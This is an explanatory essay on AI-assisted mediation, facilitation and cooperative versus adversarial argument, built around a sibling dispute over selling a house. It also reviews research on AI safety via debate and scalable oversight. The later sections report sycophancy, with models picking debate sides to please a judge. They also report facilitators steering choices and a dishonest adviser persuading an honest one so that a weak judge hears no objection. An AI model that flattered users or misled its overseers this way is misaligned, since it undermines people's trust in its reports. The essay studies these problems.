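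Anna and Ben may be in a similar position. She wants to sell, and he has talked about letting for two years. One person could want to let the house now and sell it later. In that case they disagree only about when to sell, and the main question is how Anna could get a deposit in the meantime.

People can also seem to agree when they don't. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tests how well models detect these hidden disagreements. In its sample from real meetings, only 18.1% of them were about what a word meant. Others were about which criteria to apply or what procedure to follow, for example. If Anna and Ben agreed to let the house for exactly two years, they could still have different ideas about who would decide what to do with it afterwards.

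An assistant can correctly describe where two people differ without identifying their cruxes. Koçak and colleagues studied recordings, often of people who had never spoken to each other, and nobody asked the speakers what would change their minds. They point out that a real conversation might clear up some differences and reveal others. An assistant that has read Anna's messages can suggest what Ben's crux might be, but she has to check it with him. She could ask, "If I found another way to get my deposit, would you be happy to let the house for two years and then sell?" If Ben says no, the two years were probably not his crux.

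## What changes when the assistant serves both people?

Anna could ask Ben to use the assistant with her. If he accepts and gives his own account, the assistant stops being her adviser and becomes more like a mediator, who has no stake in the dispute and helps the people in it reach their own agreement. A facilitator does similar work for group discussions, whether or not there is a dispute. Moderators mostly enforce rules, and *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) points out that removing people's comments rarely addresses what they disagree about.

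### Working from two accounts

| Task | An assistant that only Anna uses | An assistant that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what Ben thinks | Relies on what Anna types or pastes in | Asks Ben |
| Setting out starting points | Lists what Anna thinks they agree on | Asks both to confirm or correct each point |
| Recording agreements | Has only Anna's version | Gives both the same written record |
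| Advising on tactics | Can tell Anna which argument is strongest | Shouldn't do this for one of them behind the other's back |

With two accounts, the assistant can notice that Anna and Ben have been using different figures. Perhaps she puts the rent at £10,000 a year after costs, but an agent has told him £12,500. On his figure, savings would earn £1,000 a year more than letting, rather than £3,500. They could both be honest and still not notice the difference for weeks.

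The assistant could then take them through the opening stage of a critical discussion, which they skipped. It would draft a list like this and ask each of them to correct it:

- **Agreed:** The house is worth about £300,000, and savings pay 4.5%.
- **Disputed:** What the rent would be. Both will accept a second agent's figure.
- **Not agreed:** That whichever option earns more is the better one.

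The same list can record what Anna and Ben concede later, but offers need a separate heading. If Ben accepts that savings would earn more, the record would stop him from going back on it and stop Anna from treating the concession as consent to a sale.

The assistant should still check factual claims that both siblings accept, such as their father's rule about house prices.

### New duties

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes a common view of mediation, in which the mediator stays neutral and helps people settle voluntarily. An assistant that serves both siblings therefore can't also try to win the dispute for Anna.

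It also has to keep secrets, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose Ben wants to buy Anna's half of the house. Anna privately tells the assistant that she would take as little as £140,000, and Ben tells it that he would pay up to £155,000. If the assistant suggests the midpoint, £147,500, and Ben knows how it chose that figure, he can work out Anna's limit:

2 × £147,500 − £155,000 = £140,000

He could then turn the suggestion down and offer £140,000. The assistant could more safely start with a figure that doesn't depend on their limits, such as £150,000, half the valuation, and ask each of them privately whether they would accept it. If both say yes, they have a deal. If the assistant reports only that there is no deal, someone who said no doesn't learn the other's answer, but someone who said yes can tell that the other refused.

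When only two people are involved, the assistant can't pass on a worry anonymously. In a group of five, a mediator can mention a worry without revealing whose it is, but Anna will know that any worry she didn't raise is Ben's. The assistant should agree with both of them beforehand on what it will pass on, and ask again before sharing anything sensitive. It also shouldn't help one of them mislead the other. If Ben confides that the roof is failing, the assistant can keep that to itself for the moment, but it can't tell Anna that the house is in good repair.

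Equal treatment includes understanding both people equally well. Ben finds it harder than Anna to explain what he wants, so the assistant may need to ask him more questions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that a model may misread people who have trouble expressing their views or who write in non-standard English. It suggests showing people what the model predicts about their preferences so that they can correct it.

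The model may also respond differently depending on who someone seems to be. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that, across models, receptiveness in a debate varied with the user's politics. Siblings may differ less than political opponents, but a developer could test for the problem by swapping the siblings' names and writing styles while keeping their arguments the same.

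### Rewording one person's messages

The best-known experiment on AI help during a live disagreement gave the assistant to only one of the two people. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people in the United States in October 2022 and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who didn't. The pairs discussed gun regulation in an online chat. In some chats, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT.

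On every other turn, the program held back that person's message and offered three rewordings. One restated the partner's point to show that the writer had understood it, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was simply more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it first, or send the original. People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

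The partners, who received the reworded messages, benefited most. When the writer had received at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on measures such as feeling heard and understood. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect and listen to people on the other side of the issue. Among pairs who talked long enough for four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. Only 44% of participants were in chats that long, and the comparison assumes that the suggestions didn't affect who stayed.

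The writers didn't rate their conversations detectably higher, though their reciprocity rose by nearly as much as their partners'. Neither group changed its views on gun policy any more than people in ordinary chats did. Argyle and colleagues had wanted this, because they meant the assistant to improve conversations without persuading anyone. They found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

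One objection is that the partners felt understood because of sentences a program had written. Someone can click on a good summary of another person's view without taking it in. The rise in the writers' own reciprocity suggests that the rewording wasn't purely superficial, but it doesn't show that they understood their partners better.

Polite wording can also hide a conflict. If the assistant turns Anna's "I want this house sold by June" into "I can see how much the house means to you, and I'd love us to find a way forward," Ben may think that she has dropped the June deadline. The assistant should soften the tone and keep the deadline.

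Two more recent studies suggest that the tone of a dispute can soften without people disagreeing any less. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that political replies written with AI help were milder towards opponents but tended to reinforce the views of people who already agreed. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, had language models write calming messages for quarrels on Reddit, then had a small model simulate how the users would have replied. The simulated replies contained fewer toxic words and exclamation marks, but were almost as argumentative as before. This isn't necessarily a failure, since people can argue both fiercely and fairly, but it means that politer replies are poor evidence that people have resolved their dispute.

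Li and colleagues also compared the models' messages with ones that trained people had written for similar threads. The models' messages were harder to read and much longer, and they contained fewer questions.

### Writing a statement that everyone can accept

In the Argyle experiment, the two people still wrote to each other. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" does away with direct contact. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round took about 15 minutes:

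1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each person would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to choose the best.
3. People rank several of the winning drafts and write private criticisms of the one that comes top.
4. The system writes revised statements in light of the criticisms, and people rank those too.
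5. They choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

To compare the system with people, the researchers trained one participant in each of 75 groups to act as mediator and promised them a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The group preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison left out the criticism stage. The AI's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

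In the main experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split 3–2 scores 20 and a group split 4–1 scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, as they would if one person joined the majority in every fifth 3–2 group and nobody else changed sides. In one set of groups, the share in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The researchers found a similar drop in division among 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

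People who only read and rated each other's opinions became no less divided, so the statements seem to have helped reduce division. But in an exploratory analysis, opinions converged about as much in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The benefit may therefore come from having a go-between who hears everyone privately and proposes wording, rather than from anything special about AI.

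People in the minority made up 29% of their groups. On average, their opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements and a higher weight of 0.36 in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority.

However, an average can't protect any particular group. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the system's voting rule favours majorities. In their example, a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people see no difference between the neutral statements and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. They propose that any part of the group should be able to block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives. A fifth of the group, for example, could block a statement if they all preferred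 the same set of more than 80% of the alternatives. If the group were only Anna and Ben, each could block anything in the bottom half of their own ranking. So far, they have tested this on preferences that ChatGPT generated, not on people.

Summaries can also obscure minority views before any vote takes place. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for AI-supported deliberation but cite evidence that language models' summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and depend on the order in which the model reads the contributions. They prefer systems that find agreement in what people have written to systems that write the agreement for them.

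*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may work against deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of where they still differ.

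That reply works only if the statement does record the differences. Anna and Ben might both vote enthusiastically for "We both love the house and want what's fair" without getting any closer to an agreement. The system also doesn't check facts, so it could include their father's theory about house prices in a well-written joint statement even if the theory is wrong. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Anna and Ben might get a better text by never speaking to each other, but they will presumably keep seeing each other after the dispute, so this matters more for them than for strangers discussing the voting age.

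### AI mediators in live disputes

Hale and Gratch tested a dispute that was more like a family argument. They had 164 people play an online seller whose customer says the basketball shirt he bought for a sick nephew is the wrong one. Buyer and seller have posted bad reviews of each other, and they argue about a refund, the reviews and an apology. Each seller had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

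| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI did appear to calm people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI stepped in to 0.18 afterwards, while there was no detectable fall when humans mediated. Another model scored the emotions, and its scores matched people's scores moderately well for anger but not at all for fear.

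The AI also suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it might propose a full refund if the buyer returned the shirt and paid the postage, while a human mediator might say only that both sides would have to compromise. When the two sides cared about different things, disputes with the AI mediator tended to end with more combined value for them, but this result was borderline.

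The buyer in every dispute was an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the experiment shows how an AI mediator affects one angry person rather than two. It also doesn't show how the AI would compare with a professional mediator. Better timing may be one advantage a professional has. In their research survey, *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025) note that stepping in too late risks escalation, while stepping in needlessly can make a discussion more toxic.

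### How a facilitator can steer

A mediator that proposes solutions can influence which one people choose, even if it is meant to be neutral. The clearest evidence comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In the larger of its two experiments, 675 people in groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities. Each group had one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as agreeing too soon.

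Neither AI detectably increased agreement, though there was little room for improvement because most groups agreed anyway. But the AIs changed what people chose. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller with the problem-spotting AI than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points smaller with the summarising AI. If Anna and Ben were dividing £300,000, 5.5 points would be £16,500.

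The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and they found a likely cause by reading the transcripts. The AIs often repeated the splits that participants had proposed, which could make an unusual proposal seem more reasonable. An assistant could do this to Anna without being biased against her. If Ben once mentioned paying £130,000 for her half and the assistant repeated that figure in every summary, he and Anna might end up haggling around it.

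People would not necessarily notice. Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but the number of messages from each person was no more equal than before. Another experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), found wider participation. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 39% to 47% of other groups, including those with a human facilitator. The two results are compatible, since a quiet person can add one new fact and still say much less than everyone else.

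Tests on participation platforms, websites where citizens discuss public decisions, suggest a more modest role for AI. *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) describes two AI tools for one such platform, adhocracy+. One of them shows people comments they are likely to disagree with and invites them to reply. According to Enríquez and colleagues, a 2025 test found that this tool increased participation and improved people's opinion of the discussion without making them feel less in control. Given the charity experiment, a good opinion of the discussion is weak evidence that it was fair, but a tool that only shows people each other's comments has fewer ways to steer them than one that writes the summary.

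The assistant could quote Anna's and Ben's proposals, offer several options rather than one recommendation, and let both of them correct every summary before recording it.

### What Anna can use on her own

Ben may not want an AI mediator. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment, reports an "AI penalty" in which people viewed deliberation less favorably when the same tasks were described as the work of AI rather than people. Ben also has reason to be suspicious if Anna has been using the assistant against him.

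Rewording is the benefit most likely to carry over, because in the Argyle experiment only one person had the assistant and the other person benefited most. But that assistant worked inside the chat and could respond to what the partner had just written. Anna would need to paste Ben's messages into her assistant.

She can also borrow the criticism stage from the Habermas Machine by sending Ben a draft and inviting him to change it:

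> I think we agree that the house is worth about £300,000 and that neither of us wants to fall out over it. I want to sell this year, and I think you'd rather wait. What have I got wrong?

Trade-offs carry over less well, because the AI mediator had information about both sides' priorities, whereas Anna's assistant would have to guess Ben's. It can suggest a few trades for her to ask him about, but it shouldn't present any of them as the fair answer.

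Some evidence also suggests that a private chat may not be a substitute for a meeting. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between a person and a model with earlier deliberative polls, in which people hold an organised discussion of an issue. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions narrowed in the polls but not after the conversations with models. The comparison was neither randomised nor planned in advance, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

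Advice based on one person's account isn't neutral, even when the assistant serves both people. If Anna writes "even the AI thinks we should sell," she presents advice based on her own account as an independent ruling. The assistant should leave that line out of any message it drafts and tell her why.

If Ben agrees to use an assistant with her, they should start a new conversation with memory of earlier chats turned off, and each should give their own account before reading the other's. Otherwise he would be joining a discussion with a mediator that had already spent an evening helping his sister.

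## Do cooperative exchanges find the truth better than contests?

Some of what Anna and Ben disagree about has a right answer. If they have different figures for the rent, for example, at least one of them is wrong. They could each argue for their own figure as hard as they can, or they could try to work out the rent together. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1980s about which approach is more likely to lead to the truth, and AI researchers have recently begun to compare the two in experiments.

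### What opposition is good for

People often find the flaws in someone else's argument more easily than in their own. Mercier and Sperber explain this in *Why do humans reason* (2011) by proposing that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and judge their arguments, rather than to think better on their own.

Part of their evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, which show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many pick E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Only about 10% of people solve it alone, but groups have reached 80%. Transcripts show that most group members changed their minds only once someone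 had thoroughly convinced them.

Wanting to prove something wrong also helps. In one version of the puzzle, the rule was a stereotype about a group. Group members who had an unflattering stereotype to disprove answered correctly more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for everyone else.

Mercier and Sperber conclude that one-sidedness can be an efficient division of labour. Ben looks for reasons to rent out the house, Anna looks for reasons to sell it, and each tests what the other has found. This takes less effort than having both examine every option thoroughly. But it works only among people who disagree, share an interest in the truth and will give way to a good argument. When people already agree, they tend to find more reasons for their shared view, and nobody criticises those reasons. If Anna and Ben both accept their father's theory of house prices, they could discuss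 it for hours and become more convinced of it.

Groups do not catch every kind of error. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) asked 239 Argentinian students to judge whether short logical arguments were valid. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not detectably better on the invalid arguments, which people most need help spotting.

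### How trying to win distorts judgement

Moulton (2003), in *A Paradigm of Philosophy*, first published in 1983, criticises what she calls the Adversary Method, in which philosophers test a claim against the strongest opposition they can find, on the theory that a claim which survives is more likely to be correct. She accepts this as one method among several but objects to treating it as the only rigorous one.

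One of Moulton's reasons is that people hold beliefs in connected systems, while opponents attack one claim at a time. If Anna refutes Ben's figure for the rent, he may put more weight on his other reasons for keeping the house. Moulton also points out that someone who loses a public argument can usually blame their own performance rather than their position.

Moulton's other main reason is that an argument that beats an opponent may be of little use for working out what to think. Her example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. Thomson grants her opponents that a fetus is a person, then asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. She argues that they may unplug themselves, so abortion could be permissible even if a fetus is a person. Moulton calls the paper excellent, but thinks it barely covers what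 a woman deciding about an abortion has to consider, such as her responsibilities to other people and what sort of life the child would have.

She contrasts the Adversary Method with how Socrates questioned people in Plato's dialogues. In her reading, he looked for premises the other person would accept and tried to convince them, whereas an adversary can count a point as won even if the opponent isn't convinced. Anna needs something closer to Socrates' approach, since only Ben can sign for his half of the house.

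There is also good evidence that preparing to win changes what people believe. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign experienced debaters to a side at random. The debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and despite a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy. This is a problem for the division of labour that Mercier and Sperber describe. If Anna collects only the reasons for selling, she may be a worse judge of Ben's reasons by the time she hears them.

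### Opposing a claim without attacking a person

Defenders of adversarial argument usually reply that its critics confuse opposition with aggression. The philosopher Trudy Govier distinguishes the minimal opposition involved in disagreeing with a claim from the hostility people often add to it. For example, Ben can say that Anna's figure is wrong without calling her greedy.

John Casey argues in *Adversariality and Argumentation* (2020) that even an argument that ends in agreement can be adversarial. His reason is that people can't choose their beliefs at will, and that beliefs are a burden because they affect how people feel and what they do. Someone who gives Ben a convincing argument therefore changes him in a way he didn't choose.

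A third group of philosophers holds that the right amount of opposition depends on people's interests. Two scientists who both want to know whether a drug works can cooperate by criticising each other's data. But a tenant and a landlord arguing over a deposit want incompatible things, and asking them to cooperate doesn't change that. It may even help the stronger side, which can dismiss a justified complaint as uncooperative. Katharina Stevens and Daniel Cohen also think the answer depends on the circumstances. They regard the roles of proponent and opponent as a useful default that gets in the way of cooperation, and try to work out when people may, should or must take up more cooperative roles.

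The conditional view seems the most plausible, and it fits Mercier and Sperber's findings better than an unqualified defence of contests would. Their card-puzzle groups disagreed about the answer, but nobody stood to lose if another member was right. Anna and Ben are in nearly the same position when they discuss the rent, provided that neither uses the figure against the other. The question of whether to sell is different because their interests conflict.

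### Debate as a way to supervise AI

This question matters in practice to AI researchers because, as models become more capable, people will increasingly have to supervise work they could not do or check themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, a method in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. For example, a judge who could not check a 10,000-line program might be able to check the one line that a debater says is broken.

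Early tests of debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, experiments including one by Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate did help when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting useful evidence, rather than from the judge weighing arguments better.

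More recent work has looked at when debate helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it. Adding this critic helped the judge in three of five model combinations. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

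Evidence from human judges is more encouraging, though modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then to choose again after hearing from an AI. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among those who questioned a single AI adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

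That comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers had it argue for each of the two statements in separate runs, so it defended false claims as well as true ones. Also, 57.6% is not far above what guessing would give. When the judges were models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may have been due to chance.

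### Letting the debaters change their minds

In a debate of this kind, neither side can concede. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests a method that lets them, borrowing from mediation and from double crux. It has two models act as advisers to a weaker judge:

1. Both advisers answer the same multiple-choice question independently and explain their reasoning. The researchers kept only questions on which the advisers disagreed and one of them was right.
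2. Each adviser reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every concrete conflict between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says whose argument on that point is stronger.
3. Each then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree, or until they have had five turns.
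5. The judge reads their final positions and chooses an answer. It may overrule the advisers even if they agree.

The researchers define a crux as a disputed premise, step or smaller question that they extract from the differences between the two arguments. Focusing on it is meant to narrow the disagreement to something the advisers can check. This definition is looser than CFAR's, because nothing in the procedure tests whether an adviser would change its answer if it changed its position on the crux.

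In one published example, a number puzzle, the advisers have to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and say which of five options is an intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. After reading each other's reasoning, both switched, so Claude was now wrong and GPT-4o right. Then they switched back. On the third turn, Claude pointed out that GPT-4o's calculation used only three of the four numbers, and they agreed on 3/7. The disagreement depended on whether a solution had to use all four, which the question had already stated.

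A discussion can end in three ways. The advisers may agree on the right answer, which the researchers call truth consensus. They may agree on the wrong one, an agreement trap. Or they may still disagree after the last turn, a disagreement collapse. The judge's accuracy is then approximately the sum of two parts:

- how often the advisers agree on the right answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepts an agreement
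- how often they still disagree, multiplied by how often the judge then picks the right answer

Suppose that in 100 discussions the advisers agree on the right answer in 61, agree on the wrong one in 37 and still disagree at the end of two. A judge that accepts every agreement and guesses in the other two cases will be right about 62 times. When disagreement is this rare, a more capable judge makes little difference unless it sometimes overrules advisers who agree.

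The researchers tested two pairs of advisers with two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, on three sets of expert-level questions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Who answers | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge, after two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
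| Judge, after Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Weaker adviser alone | 35.6% | 35.1% | 35.4% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set.

### How strong is that result?

Debate was a weak baseline. On every question, one of the two advisers was right, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the judges scored after reading debates. A judge who always believed the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the judges scored after Disagreement Resolution. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did better when the two advisers did not communicate.

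Always believing the stronger adviser requires knowing which one it is. The researchers partly addressed this by rerunning the test on a selection of questions where each adviser started out right about half the time. On those, Disagreement Resolution averaged about 59% accuracy and debate about 42%. Following either adviser would have given roughly 50%, so the Disagreement Resolution discussions seem to have added something beyond deference to the better model.

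The judges accepted the advisers' agreements too readily. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advisers agreed in 607 of 619 discussions, and the judge accepted 605 of those agreements. The judge's overall accuracy implies that more than a third of them were wrong. The worst results came from GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Claude alone was right on 63.6% of them, but the judges were right on only about 38% after the discussions. GPT-4o had evidently persuaded Claude to abandon many correct answers.

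Carro and colleagues found something similar when several judges discussed a question. In panels of similar judges, those who started in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of diverse judges. People who use two assistants to check each other would therefore do better to choose different models, and agreement between them isn't proof.

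The result also depended on how strong the judges were. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, Disagreement Resolution led debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points for the stronger ones, perhaps because stronger judges could follow the debates well enough to learn from them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Current judges are far more capable, but so are current advisers, and the gap in ability between them may matter more than how capable either is.

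It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from cooperation. In Disagreement Resolution, unlike in debate, the advisers share a goal and are free to change their answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. A debater who has to carry on after seeing a decisive objection breaks the ninth rule of critical discussion, which requires people to withdraw a standpoint when its defence fails. A sharp contest in which the loser could concede might have done just as well.

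Finally, the researchers assume that both advisers are trying to find the right answer. Debate was meant partly for cases where one of them isn't. If a dishonest adviser persuades an honest one to agree with it, the judge hears no objection, whereas in a debate the honest one would keep objecting. Those objections might not stop the judge from being misled, given how persuasive AI can be, but they offer some protection that a search for agreement may remove.

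### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Debate would be safer if models argued more convincingly for claims they believed. In an earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues tested this with subjective questions. They first recorded each model's view, then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with it, in one case a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice, and let the model choose which side to defend.

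The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. They were more persuasive when defending their own view, but their arguments against it received higher quality ratings in side-by-side comparisons. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

The first of these findings looks like sycophancy in another setting. If Anna asks an assistant to pick the stronger side, and it knows that she wants to sell, its choice may depend more on her wishes than on the facts about the house. The findings on persuasion are only partly reassuring, because a model can sincerely hold a false belief. Models' arguments against their own views also scored higher for quality, so Anna can't tell from a good argument whether the assistant would have reached the same conclusion if nobody had asked it to argue for one.

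### What carries over to people

The rent is the part of Anna and Ben's dispute that most resembles these experiments. They could each write down a figure and how they got it before seeing the other's, then go through the differences one at a time. Ben might find that his agent had left out insurance and repairs, and Anna might find that she had used last year's rents. Both would have to say who had the better evidence on each point, and either could change their figure.

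A model loses nothing when it adopts another model's answer, but Ben may feel that he is giving up part of his case for keeping the house. People who are tired of arguing also sometimes agree just to end the conversation, and the figure they agree on may still be wrong. In practice, the epistemic objection to critical discussion means that a second agent's estimate would be better evidence for the figure than their agreement.

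If Ben won't take part, the critic in Elasky and colleagues' study is a better example for Anna to follow than either kind of discussion. She could ask a second assistant, in a new chat, to look for mistakes in her calculation without telling it which answer she hopes for. One round may be enough, as long as she checks what it finds, because it might invent objections.

Experiments of this kind can't show whether they should sell. The researchers could score an answer as right or wrong because someone already knew the right one, but nobody has a known answer for how much a childhood home is worth against a sister's deposit. Most political quarrels raise the same problem. People can check whether a rent cap reduced the number of homes to let in a particular city, but they may still disagree about how much that matters compared with lower rents for the tenants who stayed.

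In disputes like these, a refusal to give way can be reasonable. An adviser that clings to a wrong answer about physics is making a mistake, but an employee who keeps objecting to an unfair rota after a friendly, cooperative meeting may be doing so because no one else there has to work it.

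## How could an assistant be built and tested to follow these rules?

An assistant that only Anna uses can't hold a critical discussion for two people, but it can help her with her side of one. The procedure below combines the theory of critical discussion with the research on steelmanning and cruxes. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

### The procedure

| Step | When to take it | Limit | When to skip it |
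|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user's standpoint and the type of dialogue | On every request, usually without asking | It is a guess from one side | The purpose is obvious, as in a letter asking for a deposit back |
| Ask what the other person actually said | The message would answer the other person's argument or describe their view | One question, or an invitation to paste in a message | The message only gives the user's own reasons |
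| Establish starting points | The argument relies on something the other person may not accept | The assistant can check facts, but not what the other person accepts | A law or contract already settles the point |
| State the user's case without breaking the rules of discussion | The user wants something to send | Change only what breaks a rule, and say what changed | The user wants advice, not a message |
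| Give the other side's best reply | The other person is likely to answer, and a good deal is at stake | Two or three sentences, with no rebuttal unless the user asks for one | The user declines, or the other person is threatening them |
| Suggest possible cruxes | The user wants to resolve the disagreement, or the argument keeps going round in circles | One or two, as questions to put to the other person | The question would reveal too much in a negotiation |
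| Leave the conclusion to the people | The user asks who is right | Still correct errors of fact | Someone may be in danger |

Before asking a question, the assistant should consider whether the likely answers would lead to different messages. If Anna wants to remind Ben that he owes her £40 for a plumber, his views on the house make no difference and the assistant should write the reminder. If she wants to answer his argument, the assistant needs to know what he argued. Even then, it can usually write a draft first and ask afterwards, so a user who ignores the question still has a message to send.

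An assistant that follows the rules of a formal dialogue too literally is tiresome to talk to. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) gave a model rules for educational debate and found that it sometimes questioned every statement a person made. They had to limit the number of questions and add rules about when to concede.

### What Anna would see

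Suppose Anna asks for a text that destroys Ben's argument and mentions that savings would earn £3,500 a year more than the rent. The assistant might reply:

> You could write, "I'd like to sell the house this year because I need my half for a deposit. On our figures, savings would also pay about £3,500 a year more than letting. What worries you most about selling?" I put the deposit first because Ben may point out that money you spend on a flat won't earn interest. If you paste in what he said, I can answer his points.

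She can send that straight away. But suppose she pastes in Ben's last text: "Let's just rent it out for a couple of years. I'm not ready to see it go." The assistant now has something to go on:

> He may want time more than he wants rent. If so, his best reply is that you can sell later, but you can't undo a sale. I'm going by one text, so you could check by asking him, "Is there a date when you'd be ready to sell, or would you rather keep it for good?" If he names a date, you mainly disagree about timing.

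If Anna then says that she doesn't want to analyse her brother and only wants something short, the assistant should stop there and give her two sentences:

> "I need my half of the house for a deposit, so I'd like to sell this year. Is there a date when you'd be ready, or do you want to keep it for good?"

The assistant has asked her only for Ben's own words and hasn't ruled on who is right. The short version still includes her real reason and the question about a possible crux.

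### Reasonable parrots

Researchers have already proposed assistants based on pragma-dialectics. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a child who asks ChatGPT how to convince their parents that they need a new smartphone. ChatGPT suggested showing a need, stressing practical benefits and finding the right moment, and offered to write a speech. When the researchers asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it said the answer depended on factors such as the child's age and maturity and the family's finances.

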